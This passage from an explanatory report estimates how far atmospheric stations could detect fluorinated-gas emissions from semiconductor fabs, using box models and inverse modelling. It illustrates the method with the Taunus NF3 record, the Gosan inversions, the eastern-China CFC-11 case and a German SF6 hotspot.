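Not every station is this precise. *Substantial increase in perfluorocarbons CF4 (PFC-14) and C2F6 (PFC-116) emissions in China* (An, Prinn and colleagues, 2024) reports a CF4 precision of 0.5 percent for the continuous instrument in the authors' Chinese network and 1 percent for flasks, which staff fill at a station and send to a laboratory. One percent of the baseline is 0.9 ppt, so a flask sample would need an enhancement of nearly 3 ppt to pass the same test.

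### How much a fab adds to the air

A simple box model gives the size of the enhancement. Suppose the wind carries the exhaust away at a steady speed, and the gas mixes evenly between the ground and a certain height. This mixing height is the top of the layer that heat and turbulence from the ground keep stirred. As the plume travels, it also spreads sideways. The amount of gas in each cubic metre is then:

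*enhancement = emission rate ÷ (wind speed × mixing height × plume width)*

Take a wind of 5 m/s, a mixing height of 1,000 m and a plume one fifth as wide as the distance it has travelled. For Fab 8's CF4 at 30 km, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Fab 8 reported 9.09 tonnes for the year. Dividing by the 31.6 million seconds in a year gives 0.288 g per second.
2. At 30 km the plume is 6,000 m wide, so the air carrying it amounts to 5 × 1,000 × 6,000, or 30 million cubic metres per second.
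3. Each cubic metre therefore contains 0.288 g ÷ 30 million, or 9.6 billionths of a gram, of extra CF4.
4. A mole of CF4 weighs 88 g, so this is 0.109 billionths of a mole. A cubic metre of air near the ground contains about 41 moles of gas. Dividing one by the other gives 2.7 parts per trillion.

In this model the enhancement is inversely proportional to distance, because only the plume's width changes. The table lists enhancements in ppt, calculated the same way for the other gases and for the small fab, assuming Fab 8's abatement.

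| Fab and gas | Release (kg a year) | At 30 km | At 100 km | At 500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 8, CF4 | 9,090 | 2.7 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Fab 8, NF3 | 340 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.007 |
| Fab 8, C2F6 | 82 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.0009 |
| Fab 8, SF6 | 5 | 0.0009 | 0.0003 | 0.00005 |
| Small fab, CF4 | 1,730 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Small fab, NF3 | 65 | 0.024 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Small fab, C2F6 | 16 | 0.003 | 0.0009 | 0.0002 |
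| Small fab, SF6 | 0.9 | 0.0002 | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |

Fab 8's CF4 signal is about 20 times the instrument's precision at 30 km and barely above it at 500 km. Its NF3 signal is only twice the precision even at 30 km. C2F6 and SF6 from a fab with Fab 8's abatement would be undetectable at any of these distances.

Different abatement or older equipment would change the ranking of the gases. The next table gives the distance at which each gas falls to three standard deviations, again in ordinary weather. Emissions from the old-fashioned fab are based on EPA's 2010 emission factors. Like the small fab, it makes 5,000 wafers a month.

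| Fab | CF4 | NF3 | C2F6 | SF6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 8 | 200 km | 20 km | under 10 km | under 10 km |
| Small fab, Fab 8's abatement | 40 km | under 10 km | under 10 km | under 10 km |
| Small fab, no abatement | 70 km | 60 km | 30 km | under 10 km |
| Small fab, 99% of every gas destroyed | under 10 km | under 10 km | under 10 km | under 10 km |
| Old-fashioned fab, no abatement | 80 km | 10 km | 220 km | 40 km |

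The old-fashioned fab would be easiest to detect by its C2F6, which would be detectable at more than twice the distance of its CF4 because the C2F6 baseline is so low. If a state built a fab from second-hand machines and did not abate its emissions, the fab could therefore be detectable from farther away than Fab 8, which makes five times as many wafers.

A small fab that destroyed 99 percent of every gas would add only about 0.01 ppt of CF4 to the air 30 km away, too little for current stations to detect in a single sample.

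These distances depend on emissions estimates that are themselves uncertain. Fab 8 could emit anywhere from 2.7 to 10.8 tonnes a year, depending on how much CF4 comes from chamber cleaning, and that uncertainty alone gives a range of about 60 to 240 km. The model is also unreliable within about 10 km of the fab, where the gas has not yet mixed up to 1,000 m. A station there might measure more than the formula predicts if it is under the plume, or nothing if it is just outside the plume.

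### What the weather changes

The enhancement is inversely proportional to the wind speed and the mixing height. On a windy summer afternoon, with a 10 m/s wind and mixing up to 2,000 m, every enhancement in the table would be a quarter as large. On a still night, cold air near the ground may trap the exhaust in a layer only 200 m deep. With a wind of 1.5 m/s, the enhancements would then be about 17 times the table's values. The small fab would add more than 8 ppt of CF4 at 30 km, which any Medusa would detect easily.

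Still nights help much less at long range. At 1.5 m/s, air takes between five and six hours to travel 30 km, so it can make the whole journey in one night. Travelling 500 km would take almost four days, and the sun would stir up the trapped layer each morning. Mountain stations such as the Taunus Observatory, 852 m above sea level, also benefit less from still nights than stations on low ground, because the trapped layer may pass below them.

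Still air also makes it harder to work out where the gas came from. Before estimating German SF6 emissions, Engel and Meixner discarded data from hours when the modelled mixing height was below 200 m or the wind was below 1.5 m/s, to exclude measurements that probably reflected very local conditions. That is sensible for estimating a country's emissions, but a nearby fab would be easiest to detect during some of those hours. A search for a fab should keep them for detection, even if they are useless for calculating how much it emits.

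### What repeated sampling can and cannot gain

Averaging reduces random instrument noise by a factor equal to the square root of the number of samples, so the average of 100 samples is ten times as precise as a single sample.

The station can collect useful samples only when the wind blows from the fab. A plume one fifth as wide as the distance it has traveled covers an angle of about 11 degrees, or one thirty-second of a circle. If the wind came equally often from every direction, about 140 of the year's 4,400 samples would contain the plume. Averaging them would reduce the CF4 noise from 0.13 to about 0.011 ppt. Fab 8's CF4 signal of 0.16 ppt at 500 km would then be obvious, and the small fab's 0.03 ppt would be nearly three times the noise. Detecting Fab 8's NF3 would still be doubtful, because the signal would be 0.007 ppt and the noise 0.005 ppt.

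At that range, baseline uncertainty and model error are bigger problems than instrument noise. The baseline varies as air arrives from different latitudes and heights, and Püschel and colleagues assume an uncertainty of 0.5 ppt in their modelled CF4 baseline. For each CF4 measurement they assume an uncertainty of at least 2.0 ppt, most of it for model error caused by imperfect winds, mixing and grid resolution. They call the value arbitrary, but it is about 15 times the instrument's precision, which they consider small enough to leave out of the calculation.

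Those errors are not independent from one sample to the next, since a weather model that gets the wind wrong at noon will probably still be wrong at two o'clock. An and colleagues average their continuous measurements over 24 hours for this reason. If the errors were independent, averaging 140 samples would reduce the uncertainty from 2.0 ppt to 0.17 ppt, about the same as Fab 8's signal at 500 km. Counting one independent sample a day leaves only about 12 useful ones a year, and the uncertainty is then nearly 0.6 ppt.

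Repeated sampling also cannot separate a fab's emissions from those of another steady source in the same direction. If a smelter stands behind the fab, more samples will give a more precise total for the two. A year of data is most useful at moderate distances, perhaps 50 to 200 km, where a fab's signal is close to the detection limit but the wind direction still gives some definite information about where the air has been.

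### A test in Germany

Germany is a good place to check these calculations because it has declared fabs and a modern Medusa instrument. The Medusa, at the Taunus Observatory, first measured outside air on 5 February 2023, starting the country's first regular record of NF3. Engel and Meixner report that the baseline rose from 3.3 ppt that month to 4.0 ppt in February 2025 and about 4.2 ppt by mid-2025. This rise is mostly global, so it is weak evidence about German sources.

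Only three events in the record stood out from the baseline:

- On 5 May 2023, two samples were about 0.3 and 0.5 ppt above it.
- During the night of 18 to 19 January 2024, three samples were similarly high.
- In March 2025, one sample was about 0.4 ppt above it.

That makes six samples out of perhaps 10,000, if the instrument ran without long gaps. The enhancements were at least five times the usual precision, so they were probably real. Engel and Meixner found no obvious pattern in where the air had come from and considered three events too few to estimate emissions reliably.

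The box model predicts a record much like this. Germany's largest group of fabs is in Dresden, about 380 km east of the observatory, and westerly winds usually carry their exhaust away from it. When the wind blows from Dresden, a fab with Fab 8's emissions would add about 0.01 ppt of NF3 at the observatory, a sixth of the instrument's precision. The Dresden fabs would have to together release almost 7 tonnes of NF3 a year, as much as 20 Fab 8s, to add 0.2 ppt in ordinary weather. Smaller fabs in Erfurt and Reutlingen are about 200 km from the observatory. At that distance, a fab with Fab 8's emissions would add about 0.02 ppt.

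The cause of the three events is unclear. In ordinary weather, a fab like Fab 8 would have to be within about 12 km of the station to add 0.3 ppt. In still air, a detectable plume could have travelled farther. A temporary large release could also explain the events, since Fab 8 without any abatement would add about 0.3 ppt at 200 km. But a fab of that size has hundreds of separate abatement units, which are unlikely to fail together.

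Engel and Meixner conclude that NF3 sources are quite small in the region to which their measurements are sensitive. The German Environment Agency's *F-gases* goes slightly further and suggests that regional sources in Germany are currently low. That may well be true, but the Taunus record is weak evidence for the country as a whole, because it would look much the same whether the Dresden fabs released 200 kg of NF3 a year or 2 tonnes. The record does make a large, steady source close to the observatory unlikely. In ordinary weather, a plant 30 km away would reach the threshold by releasing only about half a tonne a year, and the station would have recorded it repeatedly.

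The observatory's SF6 measurements show that it can detect a strong source. Meixner and colleagues report that 18 percent of them were above the baseline, a few by more than 10 ppt. Much of that gas comes from a source in south-western Germany that releases about 30 tonnes a year. For a source of that size 100 km away, the box model gives an increase of 1.6 ppt in ordinary weather and more than 20 ppt in the still conditions described above, so the observed peaks are roughly consistent with the model.

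CF4 would have been a better test of whether the station can detect fabs, but the German project covered only SF6 and NF3. The model gives about 0.2 ppt of CF4 for a Fab 8 in Dresden, half the threshold for a single sample. Several such fabs together might exceed the threshold when the wind blew from the east. The station has operated for more than two years in a country with a large chip industry, yet none of the declared fabs is recognisable in its NF3 record. One more small fab in Dresden, declared or not, would have made no visible difference to that record.

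## How an inversion locates a source

A rise in CF4 at a station could come from a small source nearby or a large one far away. Researchers use an inversion to try to tell them apart, comparing a year of measurements with the paths the air took to reach the station. They can estimate a country's emissions this way and identify industrial areas close to the station. A single fab is harder to find because the amount of gas it adds at the station is usually smaller than the possible error from modelling winds and mixing.

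### Following the air backwards

The calculation begins with a transport model, a program that uses archived weather data to trace where the air has been. Arnold and colleagues used NAME, the UK Met Office's model. For every hour of measurements, they released 5,000 simulated particles at the station and traced them back 30 days. The particles follow the modelled wind, plus random movements that represent turbulence, so they spread out as the model goes further back in time. Püschel and colleagues used stations all over the world and traced 50,000 particles back 100 days.

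Air picks up factory gases mainly near the ground, so NAME recorded how long the particles spent in the lowest 40 m above each square of a map. The result, called a footprint, shows how much emissions from each square would have affected that hour's measurement. The effect is large for squares just upwind and zero for squares the air never crossed. One backward run covers every possible source, whereas forward modelling would need a separate run for each.

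The footprints together form a large table called the sensitivity matrix, H, with a row for each measurement and a column for each square. In the box model from the previous section, a source 100 km upwind adds 0.088 ppt of CF4 for every tonne it emits per year. The entry in H for that source's square would be 0.088 for an hour with that wind and zero for an hour when the wind blew from elsewhere.

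Because these gases hardly break down or wash out, doubling a source's emissions doubles its enhancement. The whole problem then fits into one line:

*y = Hx + error*

Here y is the list of measurements, x is the list of unknown emissions, and the error term covers inaccuracies in the instrument and the model. Analysts measure y, calculate H and estimate x.

They also have to estimate the baseline, because an error in it would look like an emission. Arnold and colleagues started from measurements at Mace Head, on the west coast of Ireland, and used the inversion to adjust that baseline separately for air arriving from 11 combinations of direction and height. The adjustment was largest in summer, when more of the air came from the south.

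### Choosing between maps that fit

Many different emission maps can fit the same measurements almost equally well. Most inversions choose between them by starting from a prior, a map of what analysts expected before they looked at the measurements. They then search for the x that makes the following cost function, C, as small as possible:

*C = (Hx − y)ᵀ R⁻¹ (Hx − y) + (x − xₚ)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x − xₚ)*

If all the errors are independent of each other, this is just two sums:

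*C = sum of (modelled − measured)² ÷ (measurement and model error)² + sum of (estimated − prior emissions)² ÷ (prior uncertainty)²*

The first sum grows when a map fails to reproduce the measurements. R contains the error that analysts assign to each measurement, including the model's error for that hour, so a measurement with a large error has little influence. The second sum grows when the map departs from the prior, xₚ, which is the map analysts expected. B contains the prior's uncertainty, and where that uncertainty is large, a departure adds little to the sum. Arnold and colleagues also did not allow negative emissions in the map.

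A map with a single square shows how much these settings affect the result. Suppose Fab 8 is in that square, 100 km upwind of the station, and the prior estimate of the square's emissions is zero, with an uncertainty of 5 tonnes a year. One sample is 0.80 ppt above background. If analysts assign it only the instrument's error of 0.13 ppt, the inversion gives 8.4 tonnes a year, close to the 9.1 tonnes that Fab 8 reported. If they assign an error of 2.0 ppt, the estimate falls to 0.4 tonnes.

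The prior is a particular problem in a search for hidden fabs, because they are missing from it. Analysts often set the uncertainty of each square as a percentage of its prior emissions. In a square with no known source, that uncertainty is zero, so the inversion could never find anything there. Püschel and colleagues use 500 percent, with a minimum to avoid this problem. But for CF4 the minimum is only about 8 kg a year for a square one degree on each side at 40° latitude. If their emission map showed nothing in such a square, the inversion would heavily penalize placing a 9-tonne fab there. That setting is reasonable for estimating national totals, but a search for hidden fabs would need a different one.

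Arnold and colleagues relied much less on the prior. They took each country's total from an existing inventory and spread it evenly over the country's land, so the prior contained no information about where the factories were. They then repeated the inversion with different uncertainties. When the uncertainty in each square was 10 times the prior emissions, the prior still constrained the CF4 results for China and South Korea. Raising the uncertainty beyond 100 times hardly changed the results, which suggests that the measurements determined them.

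A weak prior leaves the estimate more uncertain. As a check, Arnold and colleagues applied their method to HFC-23, a by-product of refrigerant manufacture whose sources are well known. They estimated China's 2008 emissions at 6,800 ± 4,300 tonnes. An earlier study with three stations and a more detailed prior had found 6,200 ± 600 tonnes. The two estimates agree well, but the earlier study's reported uncertainty is much smaller, mainly because its prior was more certain.

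### What one station in South Korea could resolve

The inversion by Arnold and colleagues was the first of its kind for CF4 and NF3 in East Asia. All the regional measurements came from Gosan, a station on a 72 m cliff on the South Korean island of Jeju. The station is about 100 km south of the Korean mainland and 500 km north-east of Shanghai. Its Medusa measured the air every 130 minutes, or about 4,000 times a year if uninterrupted.

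That is not enough information to estimate emissions separately for thousands of squares. Arnold and colleagues therefore merged the squares into about 100 cells, with smaller cells where the station was most sensitive. After each inversion they chose a cell with high emissions and a strong influence on the measurements, and split it in two. After 50 rounds they had about 150 cells. They allowed no cell smaller than four of the original squares, which at South Korea's latitude cover about 3,300 square kilometres, an area 57 km across.

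The table lists their results for 2015, in tonnes.

| | CF4 | NF3 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 360 ± 110 | 600 ± 70 |
| China | 4,330 ± 2,650 | 360 ± 1,360 |
| Japan | 360 ± 570 | 110 ± 390 |
| North Korea | 0 ± 260 | 150 ± 160 |
| Taiwan | 0 ± 440 | 0 ± 270 |

The inversion worked well for South Korean NF3 because the sources were close and their plumes were still strong when they reached the station. NF3 from China travelled farther and arrived more diluted, especially from the western provinces. The Medusa also measures NF3 less precisely than CF4, which made the baseline less certain and weak plumes harder to separate from it. The Chinese result is therefore compatible with anything from no emissions to more than twice South Korea's.

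Some of the estimates for Taiwan are zero, even though its many fabs certainly emit both gases. Gosan is not very sensitive to emissions from Taiwan, and in 2008 and 2013 the inversion may have attributed Taiwanese CF4 emissions to southern China. An estimate of zero is therefore weak evidence that a country has no fabs, unless the uncertainty is also small.

Within South Korea, the inversion placed most of the CF4 emissions in the north-west, where two cells stood out in 2013, 2014 and 2015. Each year's inversion used different measurements, so this agreement is fairly good evidence that the sources were real. The inversion also placed some of the NF3 emissions on the south-east coast, near a plant in Ulsan. If that plant was the source, the method located a real factory, but one that makes NF3 rather than chips.

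Even the best of these national totals is far too imprecise to reveal one more fab. The uncertainty for South Korean NF3 is 70 tonnes, about 200 times the emissions Fab 8 reported for a year. For CF4 it is 110 tonnes, which is still 12 times what Fab 8 reported.

### The false jump of 2012

The inversion estimated that China emitted 8,250 tonnes of CF4 in 2012, twice the figure for 2011 and almost three times the figure for 2013. That would have been 74 percent of the world's emissions. The global baseline showed no such increase, and Arnold and colleagues concluded that the jump was very likely false. An and colleagues later used stations inside China and estimated 4,700 tonnes for 2012.

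The most likely cause was that the inversion put some emissions in the wrong cells. Gas from a distant source arrives more diluted, so a distant cell must emit more than a near one to produce the same enhancement. In the box model, moving a source from 100 km to 300 km away triples the emissions needed. If the inversion wrongly shifts emissions from eastern China to cells farther west, its estimate of China's total rises even though the measurements have not changed. An inversion that uses a single station is especially prone to this error because all its measurements come from the same place.

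The 2012 estimate was too high by roughly 3,500 tonnes, about 1.4 times its stated uncertainty of 2,590 tonnes. That error is not extreme given that uncertainty, but it is equivalent to the emissions of nearly 400 Fab 8s. Analysts could recognise the jump as false only because it was large enough to contradict the global total, which could not reveal an error the size of one fab.

More stations reduce this problem but do not remove it. Püschel and colleagues used 52 stations and still suspect that an increase in their US results for 2022 and 2023 is false. They had fewer measurements for those years, mainly because recent data from China were missing. They think the inversion may have underestimated emissions elsewhere and compensated by overestimating them in the United States.

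### A fab behind a declared source

Suppose a declared factory emits 50 tonnes of CF4 a year and lies 100 km west of a station. An undeclared fab with Fab 8's emissions lies 300 km west of the station, directly behind the factory. When the wind blows from the west in ordinary weather, the box model gives the following enhancements:

- The factory adds 50 × 0.088, or 4.4 ppt.
- The fab is three times as far away, so each tonne adds a third as much. Its 9.09 tonnes add about 0.27 ppt.

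The station measures 4.67 ppt, of which 4.40 ppt comes from the factory and 0.27 ppt from the fab. The instrument's precision of 0.13 ppt would be good enough to detect a difference of 0.27 ppt, but a 10 percent error in the modeled plume from the factory would be 0.44 ppt, more than the fab's entire contribution.

A model error of 10 percent is not a pessimistic assumption. *European HFC emissions evaluated with multiple atmospheric inverse models* (De Longueville, Melo and colleagues, 2026) describes three inversion systems that European researchers currently use. One of them, the Met Office's InTEM, assumes a model error of at least 10 percent of a pollution event, and more for weak events.

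If the errors were random, averaging the year's 12 or so independent days with the right wind would shrink the error from 0.44 ppt to 0.13 ppt, about half of the fab's signal. But some errors repeat, and a longer record will not correct them. For example, the model might always set the mixing height 10 percent too low.

The factory alone could produce the extra 0.27 ppt by emitting 53 tonnes instead of 50, and even a perfect transport model would not rule this out. To infer a hidden fab, analysts would have to know the factory's emissions to within 6 percent, but the calculated CF4 emissions of a fab like Fab 8 may be wrong by a factor of two or three. The inversion might also place a nonexistent 9-tonne source 300 km away if it used the declared 50 tonnes when the factory really emitted 53.

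A change in the wind can separate the fab's signal from the factory's. Air rarely travels 300 km in a straight line, and on some days it may cross the fab and then curve around the factory. The station would then measure only the fab's 0.27 ppt. That is just twice the instrument's precision, so convincing evidence would require several such days and a model that reproduced the air's path correctly.

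A second station 100 km north of the fab would help much more. When the wind blows from the south, the fab's plume would go straight to that station and add 0.80 ppt, while the factory's plume would pass 200 km to the east. With data from that station, analysts would estimate the fab's emissions at 9.1 tonnes. They could then subtract the fab's 0.27 ppt from the 4.67 ppt at the first station and recover the factory's 50 tonnes.

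Real inversions do this for all the stations and sources together. Arnold and colleagues recommend two stations on either side of the area of interest. Katharopoulos, Rust and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of transport model resolution and a priori assumptions on inverse modeling*, point out that two stations also sample the same source in different winds and turbulence, so the model is less likely to make the same mistake at both. In the example, though, the second station works because it happens to be in a good place. A fab making 5,000 wafers a month would add only about 0.15 ppt there, barely more than the instrument's precision.

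### Why the model matters more than the instrument

The simplest model error is a mistake in the wind direction. In the box model a plume is 11 degrees wide, so a six-degree error is enough to make the modelled plume miss a station that the real one hit. The model then predicts no enhancement where the station measured the full amount. The modelled mixing height can also be wrong. At night the mixing height can be 100 m or less, so an error of 50 m changes the predicted enhancement far more than it would on a summer afternoon.

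The grid adds another error. The smallest grid squares that Püschel and colleagues use are one degree across, or 85 by 111 km at 40° latitude. A fab's plume is only 6 km wide at a distance of 30 km. If the fab and the station are in the same square, the model cannot show whether the fab is upwind of the station.

These errors are hard to calculate, so inversions use rules of thumb. Püschel and colleagues assign at least 0.4 ppt to every C2F6 measurement, in addition to their 2.0 ppt for CF4, and raise both values when the air is heavily polluted. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. An instrument error of 0.13 ppt and a model error of 2.0 ppt therefore give a total of 2.004 ppt, so a perfect instrument would reduce the total error by only 0.2 percent.

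With errors of this size, Fab 8's CF4 would exceed three times the assigned error only within about 13 km of the station, instead of the 200 km given in the previous section. The C2F6 from an old-fashioned fab without abatement would do so within about 20 km, instead of 220 km. Averaging measurements from many days could extend these distances, but slowly. At 100 km, Fab 8 adds 0.80 ppt, and bringing the error down to a third of that would require averaging 56 independent days. At 12 useful days a year, this would take almost five years.

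Püschel and colleagues set the error at 2.0 ppt for a coarse global model, and a regional inversion could probably justify a smaller value. Arnold and colleagues let the error change with the weather by multiplying the scatter in the baseline by a factor that grows when the mixing height is low or changing quickly. The factor is about 0.55 if the mixing height varies between 1,000 and 1,100 m over three hours, and about 11 if it varies between 100 and 200 m. A measurement in the second case has 20 times the error of one in the first, and so one four-hundredth of the weight in the cost function. Like Engel and Meixner's filter for German SF6, this rule gives very little weight to measurements from still nights, which a search for a fab would need.

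Instrument precision matters again when the air is clean, the source is close and no other source is upwind. The second station in the example nearly meets these conditions. A 10 percent model error on 0.80 ppt is 0.08 ppt, which is less than the instrument's precision of 0.13 ppt.

The study by Püschel and colleagues was still a preprint at the end of October 2026, and its referees had doubts about how much detail the method can resolve. One referee was not convinced that the measurements could separate individual countries such as India, Canada and Russia, let alone areas within them. The same referee questioned the assumption that errors in the prior are similar in places within about 100 km of each other. This assumption is reasonable for gases that leak from millions of refrigerators, but for a gas that comes from a few factories, it tends to spread the emissions from a single source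 over neighbouring areas. Püschel and colleagues replied in September, but no revised version had appeared by the end of October.

### Finer grids and faster models

Better weather data would reduce some of these errors. The data that Arnold and colleagues used had a resolution of about 40 km in 2008 and 17 km by 2015. Katharopoulos and colleagues ran the same inversion with a 7 km grid and a 1 km grid, using the same measurements from Switzerland, where many major valleys are only 4 to 8 km wide.

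The coarse grid gave Swiss emissions of HFC-134a, a refrigerant, as 260 ± 49 tonnes a year, and the fine grid gave 351 ± 44. The fine-grid figure is closer to the national inventory, which reported 455 tonnes for 2019 and 415 for 2020. The fine grid also placed more of the emissions in cities and along main roads, as expected for a gas used in car air conditioning.

The two estimates differ by 91 tonnes, about twice the uncertainty reported for either inversion, so each reported uncertainty was too small to cover the possible error in its transport model. The fine grid reduced the typical mismatch between modelled and measured HFC-134a at Beromünster, one of the Swiss stations, only from 4.7 to 4.1 ppt.

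Another way to expose model error is to use several models. De Longueville and colleagues combined data from 11 European stations with two transport models and three inversion systems. For HFC-134a in north-western Europe in 2023, the average emissions estimate was 13 percent lower with one transport model than with the other. The estimates differed this much even though the region is one of the best monitored in the world and HFC-134a comes from a very large number of small leaks, which are easier to estimate than a few isolated factories. They had more trouble with HFC-23, whose emissions can be sporadic and highly localised. A fab should be somewhat easier in one respect, because these inversions assume constant emissions through the year and a fab normally runs day and night.

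Running many models at high resolution takes a lot of computing, so researchers have started to train neural networks to imitate particle models and produce footprints faster. In *Uncertainty assessment in satellite-based greenhouse gas emissions estimates using emulated atmospheric transport*, Clark (2025) ran several such networks for satellite measurements of methane over Brazil. The footprint was less trustworthy where the networks disagreed. *From Regional to Global* (2026) extends the approach to several regions, including East and South Asia. These networks also learn the particle model's mistakes, so their speed alone will not make the footprints more accurate, but it could let analysts try many more versions of the weather and get a more realistic estimate of the error.

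If analysts already have a list of suspected sites, they can also run the model forwards. Meixner, Rust and colleagues (2026) do this for HFC-23 in *Using atmospheric observations to identify point sources of halogenated trace gases*. They simulate the plume from each possible source, calculate what the stations should have measured, and compare that with the actual measurements. For a hidden fab, the list might come from satellite images or informants. Testing ten sites is much easier than searching a whole country, provided that the right site is on the list. If it isn't, a listed site in roughly the same direction might fit the measurements almost as well.

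## Two unreported sources that monitoring networks found

Air monitoring has helped expose two large unreported sources: foam makers in eastern China that emitted CFC-11, and a chemical plant in south-west Germany that emitted SF6. Counted in molecules, the Chinese emissions were about 500 times Fab 8's CF4 emissions, so detecting them is weak evidence that a station could detect a fab. The German plant emitted only about twice as many molecules as Fab 8, so it is a much closer comparison. But the authorities already knew that the plant existed, and it was the only one of its kind in Europe.

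### How scientists noticed the CFC-11

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 to blow bubbles into insulating foam. The gas damages the ozone layer, so an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, required every country to stop producing it by 2010. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam and refrigerators were still leaking CFC-11, but the amount left in them was shrinking, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly.

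Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that CFC-11 emissions had risen rather than fallen. At remote stations, the mole fraction of CFC-11 fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, then about half as fast. Using a simple model of the atmosphere, they estimated the increase in emissions at 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or about a quarter.

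Changes in atmospheric circulation, as well as new emissions, could have slowed the decline in CFC-11. Sunlight destroys CFC-11 in the stratosphere, and air that has lost some of its CFC-11 there gradually returns to the lower atmosphere. If less of that air comes down, the mole fraction at the surface falls more slowly even when emissions stay the same. Montzka and colleagues tested this with three-dimensional models and concluded that such changes could account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions.

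Two other observations supported a real increase in emissions. The difference in CFC-11 between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by half, as expected if emissions had risen in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 began to rise and fall with other industrial gases, which suggested that the source was in eastern Asia.

The global baseline could reveal this source only because it was so large. Each year, an extra 13,000 tonnes of CFC-11 adds about 0.5 ppt to the whole atmosphere. It would take about 900 fabs like Fab 8 to raise CF4 by the same amount.

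### From eastern Asia to two provinces

The 2018 paper established that global CFC-11 emissions had risen, but it pointed only loosely to eastern Asia. Rigby, Park and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China a year later, in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), though people often date that finding to 2018.

They used measurements from Gosan, the South Korean station that Arnold and colleagues had used with less success for Chinese CF4, and from Hateruma, a small Japanese island east of Taiwan. After 2012, the peaks at Gosan grew. Using two transport models and four inversion methods, they consistently traced the growth mainly to eastern China. Emissions there rose from about 6,400 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 to about 13,400 in 2014–2017, an increase of 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year. Most of the increase came from around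 Shandong and Hebei provinces.

That increase explained at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. Rigby and colleagues found no significant increase in any other region where they had suitable data, but much of the world has no station close enough to detect one. The rest of the rise could have come from those places, or from parts of China whose emissions Gosan and Hateruma barely detect.

The middle of Shandong is about 800 km from Gosan. If all 7,000 tonnes had come from one place at that distance, the box model would give an enhancement of about 50 ppt, a fifth of the CFC-11 baseline at the time. The real emissions were spread over a large area, so the peaks would have been lower. Fab 8 would add only about 0.1 ppt of CF4 at the same distance, which is less than the instrument's precision.

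The inversion could detect a source of this size without being very accurate. Its uncertainty was 3,000 tonnes of CFC-11, which is as many molecules as the CF4 emissions of about 200 Fab 8s. The uncertainty in Gosan's estimate of Chinese CF4 emissions for 2015 was similar in tonnes. The CFC-11 result is convincing because emissions in the region doubled and several methods agreed, but the same calculation could not detect one additional fab in Shandong.

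### What investigators on the ground added

Shandong and Hebei together are almost as large as Germany. The air measurements could not show which plants in that area were responsible, or even which industry. They also could not show directly whether anyone was making new CFC-11, since demolishing old buildings also releases the gas. Rigby and colleagues considered new production likely, partly because old stocks could not plausibly explain such a large and sudden increase.

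Journalists and campaigners had already identified the foam industry about ten months before the inversion showed which provinces the emissions came from. In June 2018, a month after the global finding, *The New York Times* reported that factories in Shandong were making or using CFC-11. In July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group based in London, published *Blowing It* (2018), in which 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces confirmed that they used CFC-11 to make foam.

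Global measurements indicated that somebody was probably breaking the ban on CFC-11, and investigators had good reason to suspect foam makers. Foam had been one of the main uses of CFC-11 before the ban, and the legal alternatives cost more. The regional inversion then provided independent evidence that what the foam makers had admitted to was part of a significant violation.

China responded with inspections. The Chinese authorities later said they had destroyed several illegal production sites, according to Industry Decarbonization's *Super-Emitter of the most Damaging Greenhouse Gas found in Germany*, which mentions the CFC-11 case as a precedent.

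The stations also recorded the resulting fall in emissions. Montzka and colleagues (2021) estimated in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018–2019* that global emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019 and returned to about their 2008–2012 level. Park, Western and colleagues (2021) estimated in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* that eastern China's CFC-11 emissions were 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes in 2019, slightly below their level before the rise.

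Park and colleagues also found a clue that CFC-11 had been produced in the region. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for CFC-11, were higher than expected after 2013 and began to fall a year or two before CFC-11 emissions did. The delay makes sense if factories stopped making CFC-11 but foam makers kept using their stock.

The emissions rose for about five years before anyone announced a problem, and for about six before researchers used an inversion to locate the source. Stopping the emissions took much less time. Much of the earlier delay was unavoidable, since it takes several years of data to distinguish a change in a global trend from natural variation.

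### The SF6 hotspot in south-west Germany

According to Industry Decarbonization, the CFC-11 case led to the German one by motivating the German Environment Agency to fund research on SF6. Earlier inversions had identified south-west Germany as the strongest SF6 source region in Europe. In 2020, scientists from Goethe University Frankfurt noticed unusual SF6 readings at the Taunus Observatory.

Nothing in Germany's official statistics explained a hotspot. They attributed most of the country's SF6 emissions to soundproof windows, which manufacturers used to fill with the gas. The inventory assumes that each window lasts 25 years and releases its SF6 when it is discarded. Nobody labelled the windows, so their locations are unknown, but their emissions should be spread across the country, with somewhat more around big cities.

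Meixner and colleagues tested this with measurements taken between 2020 and 2023 at 22 European sites, eight of them in Germany. Some sites have instruments that measure the air every 20 minutes, while about a dozen collect air in flasks for laboratory analysis.

Even before the inversion, the measurements gave a clue to the source's location. The Taunus Observatory and a station near Karlsruhe regularly recorded high SF6 levels, while stations in northern, eastern and southern Germany rarely did. The plant that later came under suspicion is about 55 km from the Karlsruhe station and 120 km from the observatory. In ordinary weather, emissions of 30 tonnes of SF6 a year from the plant would add about 3 ppt at Karlsruhe and 1.3 ppt at Taunus, both far above instrument noise.

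Like the inversion by Arnold and colleagues, this one started with the national total spread evenly across the country, but it still showed a hotspot in the south-west every year. The table gives estimates for that area, in tonnes of SF6. Meixner and colleagues used the Met Office's InTEM themselves. Flexinvert+ is a separate system that uses a different transport model, different weather data and fewer German stations.

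| Year | InTEM | Flexinvert+ |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 59 ± 16 | 28 ± 9 |
| 2021 | 35 ± 13 | 17 ± 5 |
| 2022 | 32 ± 12 | – |
| 2023 | 29 ± 11 | – |

The hotspot's existence is much more certain than its size. The widely quoted figure of 30 tonnes a year fits InTEM's results for 2021 to 2023, but InTEM's estimate for 2020 is twice as high. The Flexinvert+ estimates are only about half of InTEM's for both years they cover. Meixner and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the Taunus and Karlsruhe data, which only InTEM used.

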